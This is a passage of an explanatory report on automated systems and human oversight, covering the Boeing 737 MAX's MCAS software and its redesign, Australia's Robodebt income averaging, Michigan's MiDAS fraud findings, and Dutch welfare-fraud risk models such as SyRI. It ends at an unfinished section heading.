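Some people blamed the pilots of both flights. The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and his first officer more than 4,200. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500 hours, though only 103 of them on the MAX, and he had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. His first officer had just 207 hours on 737s. Inexperience may have mattered on flight 302, but it explains Lion Air 610 much less well. The behaviour of the two Lion Air crews is better evidence than flight hours. One crew's unexpected response could be that crew's fault, but the next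 crew began the same way, which suggests that the designers' expectation was wrong.

Ethiopia grounded the MAX on the day of the crash, and China did so the next day (Fehrm, 2020, *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*). The European Union's aviation regulator suspended flights with its own emergency directive (EASA, 2020). The FAA, which had certified the plane, did not ground it until 13 March.

The FAA was waiting for evidence that the two crashes had a common cause. It received satellite tracking data from flight 302 on 11 March and analysed it over the next two days. On 13 March, wreckage from the site showed that the plane had been in a configuration in which MCAS could operate. The FAA combined this evidence with the Lion Air recorder data, saw a possible link, and grounded the MAX the same day. China had grounded it earlier, when the main public evidence was that two nearly new planes of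 the same model had crashed soon after take-off within five months. That was enough to justify a temporary grounding, because a third crash would have been far worse than a few days of cancelled flights.

The fault had been in the software since certification, and the FAA had known about its effects since November. It was therefore the second crash, and its apparent link to the first, that triggered the withdrawal.

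To stop MCAS, one function of the flight-control software, regulators had to ground every MAX. They could not tell airlines to switch MCAS off and keep flying, because the plane did not meet the handling rules without it. If MCAS failed in the air, the crew could safely finish the flight, but the airline had to repair the system before the plane could fly again.

### What Boeing changed

Boeing replaced the flight-control software completely. The table compares MCAS before and after.

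| | Original MCAS | MCAS from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One at a time | Two, compared with each other |
| After the pilot trims and lets go | Could start a new full command after five seconds | Can only finish what remains of the first command |
| Activations while the reading stays high | No limit | One |
| Largest single command | 2.5 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Control left to the pilot | Repeated commands could overpower the column | The column alone is enough |

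The new software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. A warning light comes on, and the airline has to repair the fault before the next flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees because healthy sensors on opposite sides of a plane never agree exactly, so a lower threshold would switch MCAS off needlessly. A higher one would let more bad readings through.

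MCAS can still act on a single sensor in one situation. If one sensor's electrical circuit fails, the plane's computers detect the failure and rely on the other sensor. A bird could then bend that sensor's vane and produce a false reading that looked valid. The FAA considers this combination extremely improbable in a single flight, but its engineers and pilots tested it and found that MCAS would activate once and that the pilots could control the plane.

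Limiting MCAS to one activation prevents the repeated activations that the Lion Air crew could not overcome. If a pilot trims while MCAS is acting, the software pauses, and afterwards it can move the stabiliser only by what remains of the original command. It cannot start a new command until the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold and risen again, so a sensor stuck on a high reading cannot trigger it again. When a real high-angle manoeuvre ends, MCAS also returns the stabiliser to where it was, allowing for any trimming by the pilot.

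The last limit is on the stabiliser's total movement. The software compares the stabiliser's current position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference gets too large, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight, while the pilots can still hold the plane level with the column alone. The FAA does not expect this limit to be reached, because the other changes should prevent repeated commands.

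Comparing the sensors is mainly a repair, since it makes a false activation less likely. The other two changes limit what MCAS can do once activated, so they would protect a crew even if both sensors gave the same wrong reading. The best argument for narrowing a system after a failure, instead of only correcting the known fault, is that limits on its actions also reduce the damage from errors investigators have missed.

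MCAS still acts without the pilots' approval, so its level of automation has not changed, but the range of what it can do has. The FAA also began requiring that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a checklist.

Boeing also made changes outside MCAS. The two flight control computers now check each other's stabiliser commands, and the AOA DISAGREE message works on every MAX. Boeing moved some wiring that was too close together to meet a 2007 safety rule, and revised or added eight emergency checklists. Pilots must complete special training that includes time in a full flight simulator.

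### The case for removing MCAS

Some people thought Boeing should have removed MCAS. On 19 November 2019, while regulators were still assessing the new software, Jim Marko, a manager at the Canadian regulator Transport Canada, wrote that "MCAS has to go" in an email to his counterparts in the United States, Europe and Brazil. The Air Current, an aviation news site, published the email.

Marko argued that MCAS had introduced bad behaviour that the older 737 NG did not have, and that engineers were now adding more software to suppress it. New problems kept appearing. He asked whether anyone could be sure they had "wrapped a net around anything that can go wrong". He also thought the limit meant to keep the stabiliser within the pilots' control was ineffective in the version then under review. He proposed removing MCAS and accepting that the MAX would handle a little differently from the NG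 in some conditions.

Transport Canada replied that his views were "at the working level" and that it had not systematically reviewed them. The more substantial objection was that removing MCAS could break certification rules. *Canadian official's critique of 737 MAX software reflects 'working-level' view* (Lampert and Shepardson, 2019) quoted a regulatory official who said the plane was unlikely to comply without MCAS. It also quoted an industry source who thought removing MCAS would pose only a "minor" risk but that the rules would not allow it. That autumn, a panel of US and foreign regulators had also found that a MAX without such a system risked failing the requirements. The FAA was firmer in its 2020 review, which said that Boeing could not remove MCAS without a comparable replacement and had not offered one.

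This reply shows why removing MCAS was legally difficult, but not that keeping it was safer. The FAA itself says that a MAX can fly and land safely with MCAS switched off. The British Airline Pilots Association and families of people killed on flight 302 asked for a third angle-of-attack reading, because software with two sensors can tell that one is wrong but not which one, while a third would let it ignore the odd one out and keep MCAS running. The FAA answered that shutting MCAS down was enough because the plane did not need it.

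That is a good argument against requiring a third sensor, and it also supports Marko's position. If a crew can safely fly without MCAS after a fault, the system's benefit is fairly small, and even a small chance of another unexpected failure might outweigh it. But the rule on column force exists for the rare moments when a pilot is close to a stall, and losing that protection for the rest of one flight is a smaller risk than never having it on any flight. The choice depends on how likely another hidden fault is, which nobody could measure directly.

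The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the review and analysed over 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. Before the crashes it had delegated parts of certification to Boeing's own staff, but this time it made every finding of compliance itself. Marko criticised an unfinished version a year before approval, so his complaint about the stabiliser limit may not apply to the final one. His more general worry about complexity is harder to dismiss because, as the House staff pointed out, Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the original MAX complied with the rules too.

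### Return to service

The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020. For MAX planes already on the US register, the change took effect two days later, when the FAA published the directive requiring the new software. Airlines had to install it, test both sensors on each plane and make a check flight before carrying passengers again.

Regulators outside the United States made their own decisions. A Transport Canada official told a Canadian House of Commons committee that his agency was still validating the American changes after the FAA had finished. The European regulator, EASA, published the results of its own design review in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* on 27 January 2021.

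MCAS regained part of its authority when the suspension ended. The assumptions that had made the original version look safe took longer to address. Indonesian investigators had asked the FAA to review what all designers may assume about pilots' behaviour and to ensure that those assumptions are tested. The FAA brought in human-factors specialists for the MAX but left the general recommendation to future policy, which it said would need more research and work with other regulators.

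## Automated debt and fraud findings in Australia and Michigan

In the same decade that Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS when it went wrong, governments in Australia and Michigan relied on benefit recipients to correct errors in debts that software had assigned to them. Many recipients did not learn of the alleged debts until collection had begun. Australia's scheme, which became known as Robodebt, calculated welfare debts from tax records and left people to disprove them. In Michigan, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issued findings of unemployment fraud and added penalties without an official checking them first.

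MiDAS issued these automatic findings from 2013 to 2015. Robodebt ran from 2015 until November 2019. Services Australia, which now runs Australian welfare payments, lists four official names for successive versions of the scheme, but every version could calculate a debt from an annual income figure.

### How income averaging created a debt

Australian income support falls as a recipient's earnings rise, and the Social Security Act 1991 requires the government to calculate payments fortnight by fortnight. Recipients therefore reported each fortnight's earnings to the Department of Human Services, which made the payments. The tax office's records instead showed the total each employer had paid the person, often for the whole financial year.

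For years the department had compared the two records to find people who might have under-reported their earnings. Under Robodebt it also used the annual total to calculate what they owed. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, describes the method. The department divided a person's annual pay by the 26 fortnights in the year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and asked them to show otherwise. If they could not, it demanded that they repay the amount by which the supposed extra income would have reduced their benefits.

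Suppose a woman works for the first half of the financial year and earns $2,000 a fortnight, or $26,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights, and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. (These rates are simplified, not the real ones.)

| Per fortnight | First half, working | Second half, out of work |
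|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to $5,850. Robodebt could add a 10 percent penalty, which brings the demand to $6,435. The woman received $6,500 in benefits and was entitled to all of it, but the department would ask for all but $65 of it back.

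Errors of this kind usually favour the government. People tend to claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn least, so their average over the year is usually higher than their earnings while on benefits. Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, points out in a commentary for Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

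An annual total doesn't show when the person earned the money, so better programming could not have solved this. The department needed payslips or bank records, which raised the question of who would spend the time getting them.

### Removing staff checks and shifting the burden of proof

Before Robodebt, checking a suspected welfare debt mostly took up the department's time. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, gives the fullest account of how that changed. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces much of the commission's overview.

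Under the old process, the department reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle it, the officer required employers to give more specific payment details. Staff sometimes used averages, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their real income.

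Robodebt was meant to run online with as little staff involvement as possible, and its predicted savings depended on this. The system treated the tax figure as the main evidence of income even when neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent out about 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files it used to review in a year.

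Recipients became responsible for disproving a debt. They had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had closed or wouldn't help. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. It sent the letters to the last address it held, or to an online account that a former recipient might have stopped checking years before.

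In the 2015 trials, only about 40 percent of people made contact. The department therefore had good reason to expect that most people would not reply once the scheme was automatic, and that the system would decide their cases by averaging. Replying did not always prevent this. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed the annual figure, without any warning that the system would then spread it over the year. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online process.

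Robodebt fits the veto position on the scale of automation, except that the alleged debtor, rather than an official, held the veto. On the department's side, the system acted alone. A welfare officer with a veto would have known that a decision was waiting and could have demanded records from an employer.

### The legal advice of 2014 and the Cabinet proposal

The first documented warning came before the scheme had sent any letters. In late 2014, Human Services raised the idea of income averaging with the Department of Social Services, a separate department responsible for welfare policy. In-house lawyers there advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, because the Act required the use of actual fortnightly income. A policy adviser added that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong.

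In February 2015 Human Services passed on part of this warning in a brief to ministers, noting that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the brief on 20 February and agreed that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legislation.

Within two weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was needed. They left out any mention of averaging and falsely wrote that the way the government assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. The Royal Commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had changed so much, since it still promised 866,857 reviews and $1.1 billion in gross savings.

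The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the proposal. The lawyers' early written warning had correctly identified the central fault, but the people who approved the spending did not see it.

Asking Parliament to legalise averaging would have been difficult. The Royal Commission noted that the new law would have had to change, years later, the basis on which people had already received their benefits. An honest proposal would probably have failed or been reduced to something like the old manual reviews.

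### The pause and the Ombudsman's review in 2017

By December 2016, newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. Some had first heard of their debts from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the Minister for Human Services that month, explaining that averaging was inaccurate and that old records were difficult to find.

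Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to fix problems with how recipients experienced it. Some of those problems were real but unrelated to averaging. For example, the system could count the same wages twice if it failed to match an employer's name in the two records, and it sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. Fixing these problems would leave averaging in place, so the department could still demand $6,435 from the woman in the example.

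The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation on his own initiative and asked whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services first gave his office a new opinion, written in 2017 by one of its own lawyers. It concluded, without citing a statute or case, that the government could use averaged income "as a last resort" if a person provided nothing better. When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for earlier advice, the department handed over the 2014 opinion and said that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data, although the plan had always included that opportunity.

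The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during this investigation, and that this too was serious corrupt conduct. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating in line with the legislation. The department resumed the online process.

The review therefore made the scheme harder to stop, because from April 2017 ministers could quote an Ombudsman's report and critics could no longer point out that nobody independent had approved the scheme. Other outside checks had little chance of finding the legal fault. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, the government's Digital Transformation Agency got four days for a review it had expected to take four weeks, and it warned that nobody should present its work as an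 endorsement. Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC, but for help with operational problems.

Meanwhile, the government defended Robodebt in the media and attacked people who complained. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically in early 2017, because by then it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal.

### Amato and the stop in November 2019

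Robodebt continued for almost three more years, during which many recipients won individual appeals. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected income averaging in many first-tier rulings, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In 2018 the head of Human Services raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer.

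Deanna Amato, whose debt had been calculated by averaging, then challenged it in the Federal Court. The government had answered journalists with a general assurance and the Ombudsman with an unsupported opinion, but in court it would have to name the legal provision that allowed averaging. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's leading courtroom lawyer, advised that aspects of the method did not comply with social security law.

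In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. It conceded Amato's case the same month, and the court declared her debt invalid. Because of the concession, no judge had to weigh a serious argument for averaging.

Accounts differ on what ended the scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's government, which had defeated the party responsible for Robodebt, credited the Federal Court's ruling in a July 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission dates the stop to shortly after the Solicitor-General's advice. The timing suggests the advice was the trigger, since the government had it two months before the court acted. But the advice confirmed what the department's own lawyers had written in 2014, and the government would probably have had less reason to ask for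 it, or to act on it, if it had not been about to lose a court case.

### Refunds, settlements and inquiries

The old debts remained after the government stopped raising new ones based on averaging. On 29 May 2020 it announced that it would refund repayments on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and Services Australia later reduced the outstanding debts to zero, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a Royal Commission, gives an estimate of $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government had pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost $752 million, or nearly $2,000 each.

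In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement for people with averaged debts. The Commonwealth paid $112 million, including legal costs, as interest on the money it had wrongly held, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The payment compensated people for the time they went without their money, but it did not reflect what officials had known, because the Royal Commission had not yet gathered that evidence.

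The Royal Commission heard from recipients about their fear and distress, and from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its July 2023 report gave lawyers grounds for new claims, and they appealed against the first settlement. The government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further $475 million, and the court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported about 125,000 registered claimants, so the further payment averages $3,800 each.

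Holding individuals responsible took nearly as long. The Royal Commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which announced in June 2024 that it would not investigate them. According to Mondaq's *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals from the Robodebt Scheme*, it reversed that decision in 2025, after its inspector criticised its head for not stepping aside despite a conflict of interest. The investigation cleared four of the six of corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell and Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was not enough.

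Australia withdrew one use of automation but still allowed agencies to automate other decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies that automate decisions say so publicly, explain the process in plain language, give people a clear route to a review, and make the algorithms available to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. The government accepted these recommendations outright or in principle, but according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, it promised only to consider a legal framework and an auditor.

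### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Robodebt produced findings of debt, whereas MiDAS also produced findings of fraud. An overpayment can result from an honest mistake by a worker, an employer or the agency, but fraud requires intent, which is harder to establish from a mismatch between two records.

Bridge Michigan, a news site, describes MiDAS as designed to find fraud and to operate without human oversight. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used it to identify suspicious claims, issue findings and impose penalties. The agency then collected the money by taking people's tax refunds and part of their wages. On the five-position scale, MiDAS acted alone, and its findings included some of the most serious a benefits agency can make.

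People accused by the system could in principle answer a questionnaire first. The plaintiffs in the main lawsuit alleged that these questionnaires did not explain what the agency suspected or why. They also alleged that many claimants never saw them, because the agency posted them only to claimants' online accounts with the agency and sent no letter or email. Somebody who had found a job and stopped claiming had little reason to log in. As in Australia, the agency's version could go unchallenged because the person did not know about the accusation.

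In December 2016 the state released a review of fraud findings from this period. The Associated Press (2017) reported that 93 percent of the findings made by the computer system, MiDAS, were wrong. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, told Michigan Public that running the system for so long had broken federal law and was "completely reckless". He called on the state to review all the other cases.

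The agency was by then examining about 28,000 more fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reversed 47.5 percent of the cases reviewed that year, which it presented as confirming 52.5 percent. The two error rates describe different groups of cases, so the lower one does not show improvement. If staff played some part in the second group, their involvement may have roughly halved the error rate, but the agency had still wrongly accused nearly half of the people whose cases it reviewed.

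### Bauserman and the cost of a wrong accusation

*Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), a Michigan Supreme Court decision, describes how these errors affected two people. The court had to accept their account as true at that stage of the case.

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. On 3 December 2014 the agency told him that he had been ineligible and had intentionally misled it, and demanded $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested in time through the agency's website. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearings office, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void" and later returned his money.

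The agency claimed that Teddy Broe owed more than $8,000. He did not protest at first because it had sent its messages to an online account he no longer used. He wrote to appeal in April 2015, but the agency took his tax refunds in May. It rejected his appeal as late, then reversed its position that November and repaid him.

The agency's lawyers also argued that the men had sued too late. Michigan allowed six months, and in 2017 the state's Court of Appeals ruled that this period had expired. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling for Bauserman and Broe in 2019, counting the six months from the day the agency took their money. If the period had run from the notice, which people did not always see, Broe could have lost his right to sue before he learned that the agency had accused him.

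The remaining dispute was whether the men could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that they could. The majority reasoned that a constitutional right without a remedy is hardly a right, and that Michigan's unemployment law offered no adequate substitute for damages. Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create such claims.

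The dissent raises a fair point about who should make law, but the ruling gives agencies a financial reason to check an automated system's findings before accusing anyone. An agency that only has to refund what it wrongly took risks little by accusing people first and checking later, whereas one that owes damages also loses money for the wrong accusation itself. The state settled a class action over the system for $20 million that autumn, so the allegations never went to trial.

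### What replaced the automatic findings

Michigan stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings alone and brought staff back into the decisions. According to Bridge Michigan, the state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017. The state kept the software, which continued to handle claims and flag suspicious ones.

Requiring a person's approval reduced the harm the fraud software could do but did not make the software more accurate. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported on a later state audit of 20 months of fraud investigations. The auditors found that the agency had programmed its fraud detection incorrectly and had set penalties too low at least 49 percent of the time, which may have cost it $840 million. In 84 percent of a sample of 25 misrepresentation cases, the agency had assessed penalties incorrectly or not at all. The sample is small, but the result is notable because MiDAS had earlier become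 infamous for punishing innocent people.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency awarded the consultancy Deloitte a $78 million contract for a new system and expected the change to take about two years. The agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) shows that the old system had still not been replaced in December 2023. The automatic findings had stopped eight years earlier.

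### Why the warnings took so long to work

The two systems ran for different lengths of time after their early warnings.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS's automatic findings |
|---|---|---|
| Period of operation | 2015 to November 2019 | 2013 to 2015 |
| Early dated warning | Internal legal advice, late 2014 | Bauserman's protest against notices of December 2014 |
| From warning to stop | About five years | About a year at most |
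| First step towards general correction | Refund announcement, May 2020 | State review, released December 2016 |

The gap between Australia's five years and Michigan's one exaggerates the difference. Australia's count starts from a lawyer's opinion about the whole scheme, while Michigan's starts from one man's complaint, and people with findings from 2013 had probably complained before him. Robodebt lasted almost three years after the public outcry in December 2016, so Michigan still stopped making new automatic findings sooner. It was slower to correct its old ones, since it released the results of its first review only a year or more after the stop.

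Individual appeals had little effect on either system because each one overrode only a single decision. Australia's first-tier tribunal decisions were also unpublished, so a recipient or lawyer could not easily find out that others had already won the same argument. Holmes's inquiry recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions and that the departments set up systems to bring them to senior officials' attention. Without such systems, a department can lose the same argument many times and treat each loss as an isolated mistake.

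Appeals also came only from people who knew about the debt and had the time and records to contest it. People who paid because they assumed the government was right filed no complaint. If 60 percent of people never respond, a low number of successful appeals is very weak evidence that few debts are wrong.

Press reports reached more people, but journalists could not force a department to release its legal advice. The Ombudsman was better placed to get it, but his investigation failed because officials misled him. The Royal Commission proposed giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information and placing a legal duty on departments and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist him. These changes are sensible, although officials willing to mislead an investigator may also breach a duty to assist him.

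The audit of Michigan's unemployment agency published in January 2017 was at least the fifth critical one since 2011, according to the Associated Press. But it dealt largely with other failings, such as weak pursuit of employers who owed the state money. An agency under pressure to collect more money seems unlikely to question software that collects a lot of it.

### Did savings and lost staff cause the delay?

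Expected savings explain why Australia launched Robodebt better than they explain why it kept going. The budget package containing the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, 866,857 cases would have taken 43 years, so the government could not restore the old checks and still save close to what it had promised. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) quotes Holmes on how far officials would go to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

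The projection was also doubtful from the start. The old manual reviews had concentrated on the largest discrepancies, so they had probably recovered most of the money worth recovering. Adding hundreds of thousands of smaller discrepancies would not produce proportionally more debt. In the end the scheme cost the government about $565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), an estimate that predates the second settlement.

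The hope of savings should have faded as these problems became clear, but officials had another reason to continue, which grew stronger with time. Stopping because averaging was unlawful would have meant admitting that the government owed refunds to everyone it had already charged. That group was large but limited at the start of 2017, and by 2020 it included hundreds of thousands of people. Officials who had hidden the 2014 advice also risked exposure if anyone examined the law properly. Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light, which fits the delay after 2017 better than the hope of savings does.

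There is less evidence about the role of money in Michigan. The agency added penalties and interest to its demands, so false findings brought in revenue as long as nobody overturned them. Levin wanted both the fraud cases and the unemployment contingent fund audited. This evidence shows that the agency had a financial incentive, but not that officials kept the system running because of it.

The loss of staff better explains why it was hard to return to human review than why nobody stopped the automated systems. A government can stop sending debt letters in a day without hiring reviewers if it accepts recovering less money. But it needs staff if it wants to keep reviewing as many cases as the software did. Australia had never had enough compliance officers to review 20,000 cases a week, so it had no earlier workforce of that size to restore.

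Michigan's agency had also come to depend on a vendor for software changes. In its December 2023 reply to state auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said this reliance and the system's age limited how efficiently it could make necessary changes.

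## Dutch welfare-fraud risk scoring and its successors

Australia and Michigan each withdrew one system, while Dutch authorities stopped five, one after another. A court ended SyRI, a national fraud-detection system, in February 2020. By the end of 2023, the tax authority, the city of Rotterdam, the student-grant agency and the city of Amsterdam had each stopped using its own model. In March 2025, a new data-sharing law took effect, which the groups that won the case against SyRI call "Super SyRI".

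All five systems selected people for staff to investigate, and staff made the decisions that followed. This counts as advice on the five-position scale of automation, so the software had much less authority than Robodebt or MiDAS. Selection can still do harm. Suppose 3 percent of households in each of two districts have mistakes in their claims, and officials investigate 100 households in one district and none in the other. They will find about three cases in the first district and none in the second, and anyone who adjusts a model to fit those results will wrongly conclude that the first district is riskier.

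### How SyRI selected people

SyRI stands for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or risk indication system. The most detailed public description of SyRI is in the ruling that ended it, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, could ask the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to use SyRI in a joint project, and then handed over their records on the people concerned. The rules allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. The court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that SyRI could not use.

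A foundation that handled data for municipalities combined the records and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Software then checked the coded records against a risk model. The government told the court that the model assigned points for each indicator of fraud, with more points for rarer indicators, and that only totals at or above a fixed cut-off counted as potential hits.

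The government kept the model's indicators secret but had given Parliament a few examples of what might count. One was a bank balance that grew exponentially within a year. Another was a person with several lock-up garages who registered multiple vehicles in a short time. To use invented numbers, if the bank balance earned 3 points, the garages and vehicles 5, and the cut-off was 7, a person who matched only one example would stay anonymous. A person who matched both would score 8, and the foundation would decode their records and pass them on.

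Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate studied the decoded records, removed false positives and decided who deserved an investigation. The minister then sent a "risk report" on each of those people to the bodies running the project. No agency could penalise anyone based on a risk report alone. The software alone determined whose records the analysts saw.

Even so, the court held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life. The report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. The government had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a report on them. The court did not decide whether such a report amounted to automated decision-making under European data protection law, because it could settle the case without doing so.

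### Linking records before there was a law

Dutch agencies had been linking records for about a decade before SyRI had its own legal basis. In 2005 a project called Waterproof compared water companies' consumption figures with the registered living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. The data protection regulator's criticism of the project is the earliest documented warning in the court's account. Investigators responded by handling the data more tightly, in a closed environment known as the "black box", but they continued to link records and build risk profiles there until 2010.

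Parliament gave SyRI an explicit legal basis from January 2014. The ministry launched five projects under the new rules and confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

### The ruling under Article 8

In March 2018 a coalition of civil rights groups and two well-known writers sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV later joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A government may interfere with that right if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate purpose such as the country's economic well-being, and is necessary in a democratic society. Necessity includes proportionality, so the court had to weigh the intrusion against the benefit.

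The court accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, citing uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. It thought public bodies should use new technology to fight fraud, and it did not require proof in advance that SyRI worked. It left open whether the law was clear enough because it found SyRI disproportionate.

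Officials kept the risk model secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to it, and this secrecy weakened the government's case more than anything else. They described the model as a simple decision tree, but the judges could not verify this or see how the inspectorate had validated the indicators. For the same reason, someone named in a risk report would have struggled to defend themselves. The court also saw a risk that the model would unintentionally link fraud to low income or a migrant background. The analysts' review was not enough to remove that risk, because outsiders did not know how the analysts made their final selection.

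The court also objected that no independent party reviewed a project before it began. Each participating body judged whether its own data were necessary, but no outsider weighed the intrusion on privacy from all the data combined. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

The government had a fair reason for secrecy, since people who know the cut-off can try to stay just below it. The court objected that SyRI was secret and lacked other legal safeguards to make up for that. Its ruling leaves room for a secret model that an independent body has inspected.

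On 5 February 2020 the court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect because they lacked sufficient safeguards, and the government did not appeal. The judges left in place the more general provision that let the same bodies share data to fight fraud. They also refused to order the government to publish its risk models or destroy the data it had collected. They did not find that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, and they could not assess its accuracy without access to the model.

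### The childcare-benefits scandal

SyRI and the model used in the childcare-benefits scandal were separate systems, though some accounts merge them. In that scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayments. Its benefits office ran the childcare model itself and used it to score parents' applications for help with childcare costs, whereas SyRI combined records from several agencies. The SyRI ruling did not deal with the childcare model.

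The tax authority introduced the model in 2013. It learned from earlier applications which features went with errors or misuse, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the staff were not told why an application had scored highly. They therefore had to search for a problem without knowing what it might be, and any small omission can then seem to confirm the score. The model also used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as an input. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

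The model caused only part of the harm. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who had used the same childminding agency. They applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who could not account for a small part of the costs had to repay the entire benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not prove she had paid €200 of her own share could owe all €10,000. Officials had chosen this reading of the law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. A more accurate risk model would have spared some parents an investigation, but it would not have reduced what the investigated parents had to repay.

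The ruling ended SyRI, but the tax authority withdrew the childcare model in stages. It removed nationality from the model in October 2018 and later stopped using the model altogether. By then journalists and two members of parliament were exposing the wider affair. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

The government promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 of them. In a Senate debate in June 2024, recorded in the Eerste Kamer's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, a senator said that the costs were billions higher than expected and still rising, and that the parents' children had suffered too.

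### Rotterdam's welfare model and the student-grant checks

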